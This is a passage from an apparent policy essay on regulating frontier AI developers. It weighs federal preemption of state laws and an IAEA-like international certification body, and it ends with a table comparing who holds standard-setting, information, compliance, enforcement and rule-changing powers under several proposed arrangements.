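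Another argument for preemption is democratic. Developers usually release one model for the whole country, so they may find it simplest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. If that state were Illinois, its voters would in effect choose the level of risk for people in Ohio, who can't vote there.

Opponents answer that Ohioans elect members of Congress, who could have passed a law at any time but have not. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants a federal floor and warns against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. An early version of the FRONTIER Act proposed a compromise in June that would displace state laws for only three years. One safety group still thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A time limit gives Congress a reason to update its rules,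 but three years is a long time when models become outdated within months.

Much of the dispute depends on what replaces the state law. Congress could replace Illinois's audits with equally good federal ones, which would move the obligation from one public authority to another. But if it displaced the audits without requiring anything similar, developers would answer to fewer people than before. Congress could avoid this by letting each state rule lapse only when a federal rule on the same point takes effect.

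The same question arises above the national level, since a pathogen made with the model's help would spread beyond the United States. In the Financial Times, Altman proposed an international body that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA can report a country to the United Nations Security Council but cannot punish it itself. Altman's proposed body would have more leverage, because it could deny uncertified countries and companies access to frontier models and markets.

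The forum would also differ from the IAEA in having a leader, the United States. That works well enough when the developer is foreign, but if the developer is American and has the US government's support, the forum would have to act against its own most powerful member. Other countries would gain a reason to follow the forum's rules but might not get a vote on them. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards, and would reserve seats for allied governments from the start.

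National oversight would have some influence abroad without a treaty. Kahn observes that many countries already rely on the American drug regulator's decisions, and they might come to rely on an American AI test too. Hadfield and Freedman suggest that a country too small to test models itself could choose which other countries to trust and admit only models that a licensed verifier in one of them had approved. None of these plans would cover a model that a government built in secret for its own military, because nobody would seek permission to sell it.

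### The arrangements compared

The table shows who would hold each power in the example if each arrangement worked as its text or its supporters describe.

| Arrangement | Setting the standard | Obtaining the information | Judging compliance | Imposing consequences | Changing the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer; the state and the public get summaries | Developer, then a court | A court, through fines | Developer, if it publishes the change; legislature |
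| EU AI Act and Code | Developer, subject to challenge by the Commission | Developer, evaluators and the AI Office | The Commission | The Commission, through fines, restrictions or recall | Developer, subject to challenge; EU legislators |
| Compulsory licensed verifiers | Government | Verifier | Verifier | Government, by barring uncertified models | Government for outcomes, verifiers for tests |
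| Opt-in verifiers (Ball) | Private body | Private body | Private body | Private body, through loss of legal protection | Private body; developer can leave |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, through its prices | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer, by charging more or refusing cover | Insurer; legislature sets the minimum cover |
| FINRA-style body, voluntary phase | Industry-funded body | The body, if the developer submits the model | The body | Nobody | The body |
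| FINRA-style body, mandatory phase | Industry-funded body | The body | The body | The body, by keeping the model off the US market | The body, under federal supervision |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developer | CAISI and certified assessors; the public gets the findings | CAISI advises; developer decides | Nobody can block; penalties for breaking disclosure and safety duties | Developer for its limit, Congress for the law |
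| Amodei's June plan | Government | Agency or authorised testers | Government | Government, by blocking or withdrawing the model | Government, within limits set by law |
| Anthropic's October draft | Congress | Registered evaluators | Evaluators, then a judge | A judge, if the risk is imminent | Congress |
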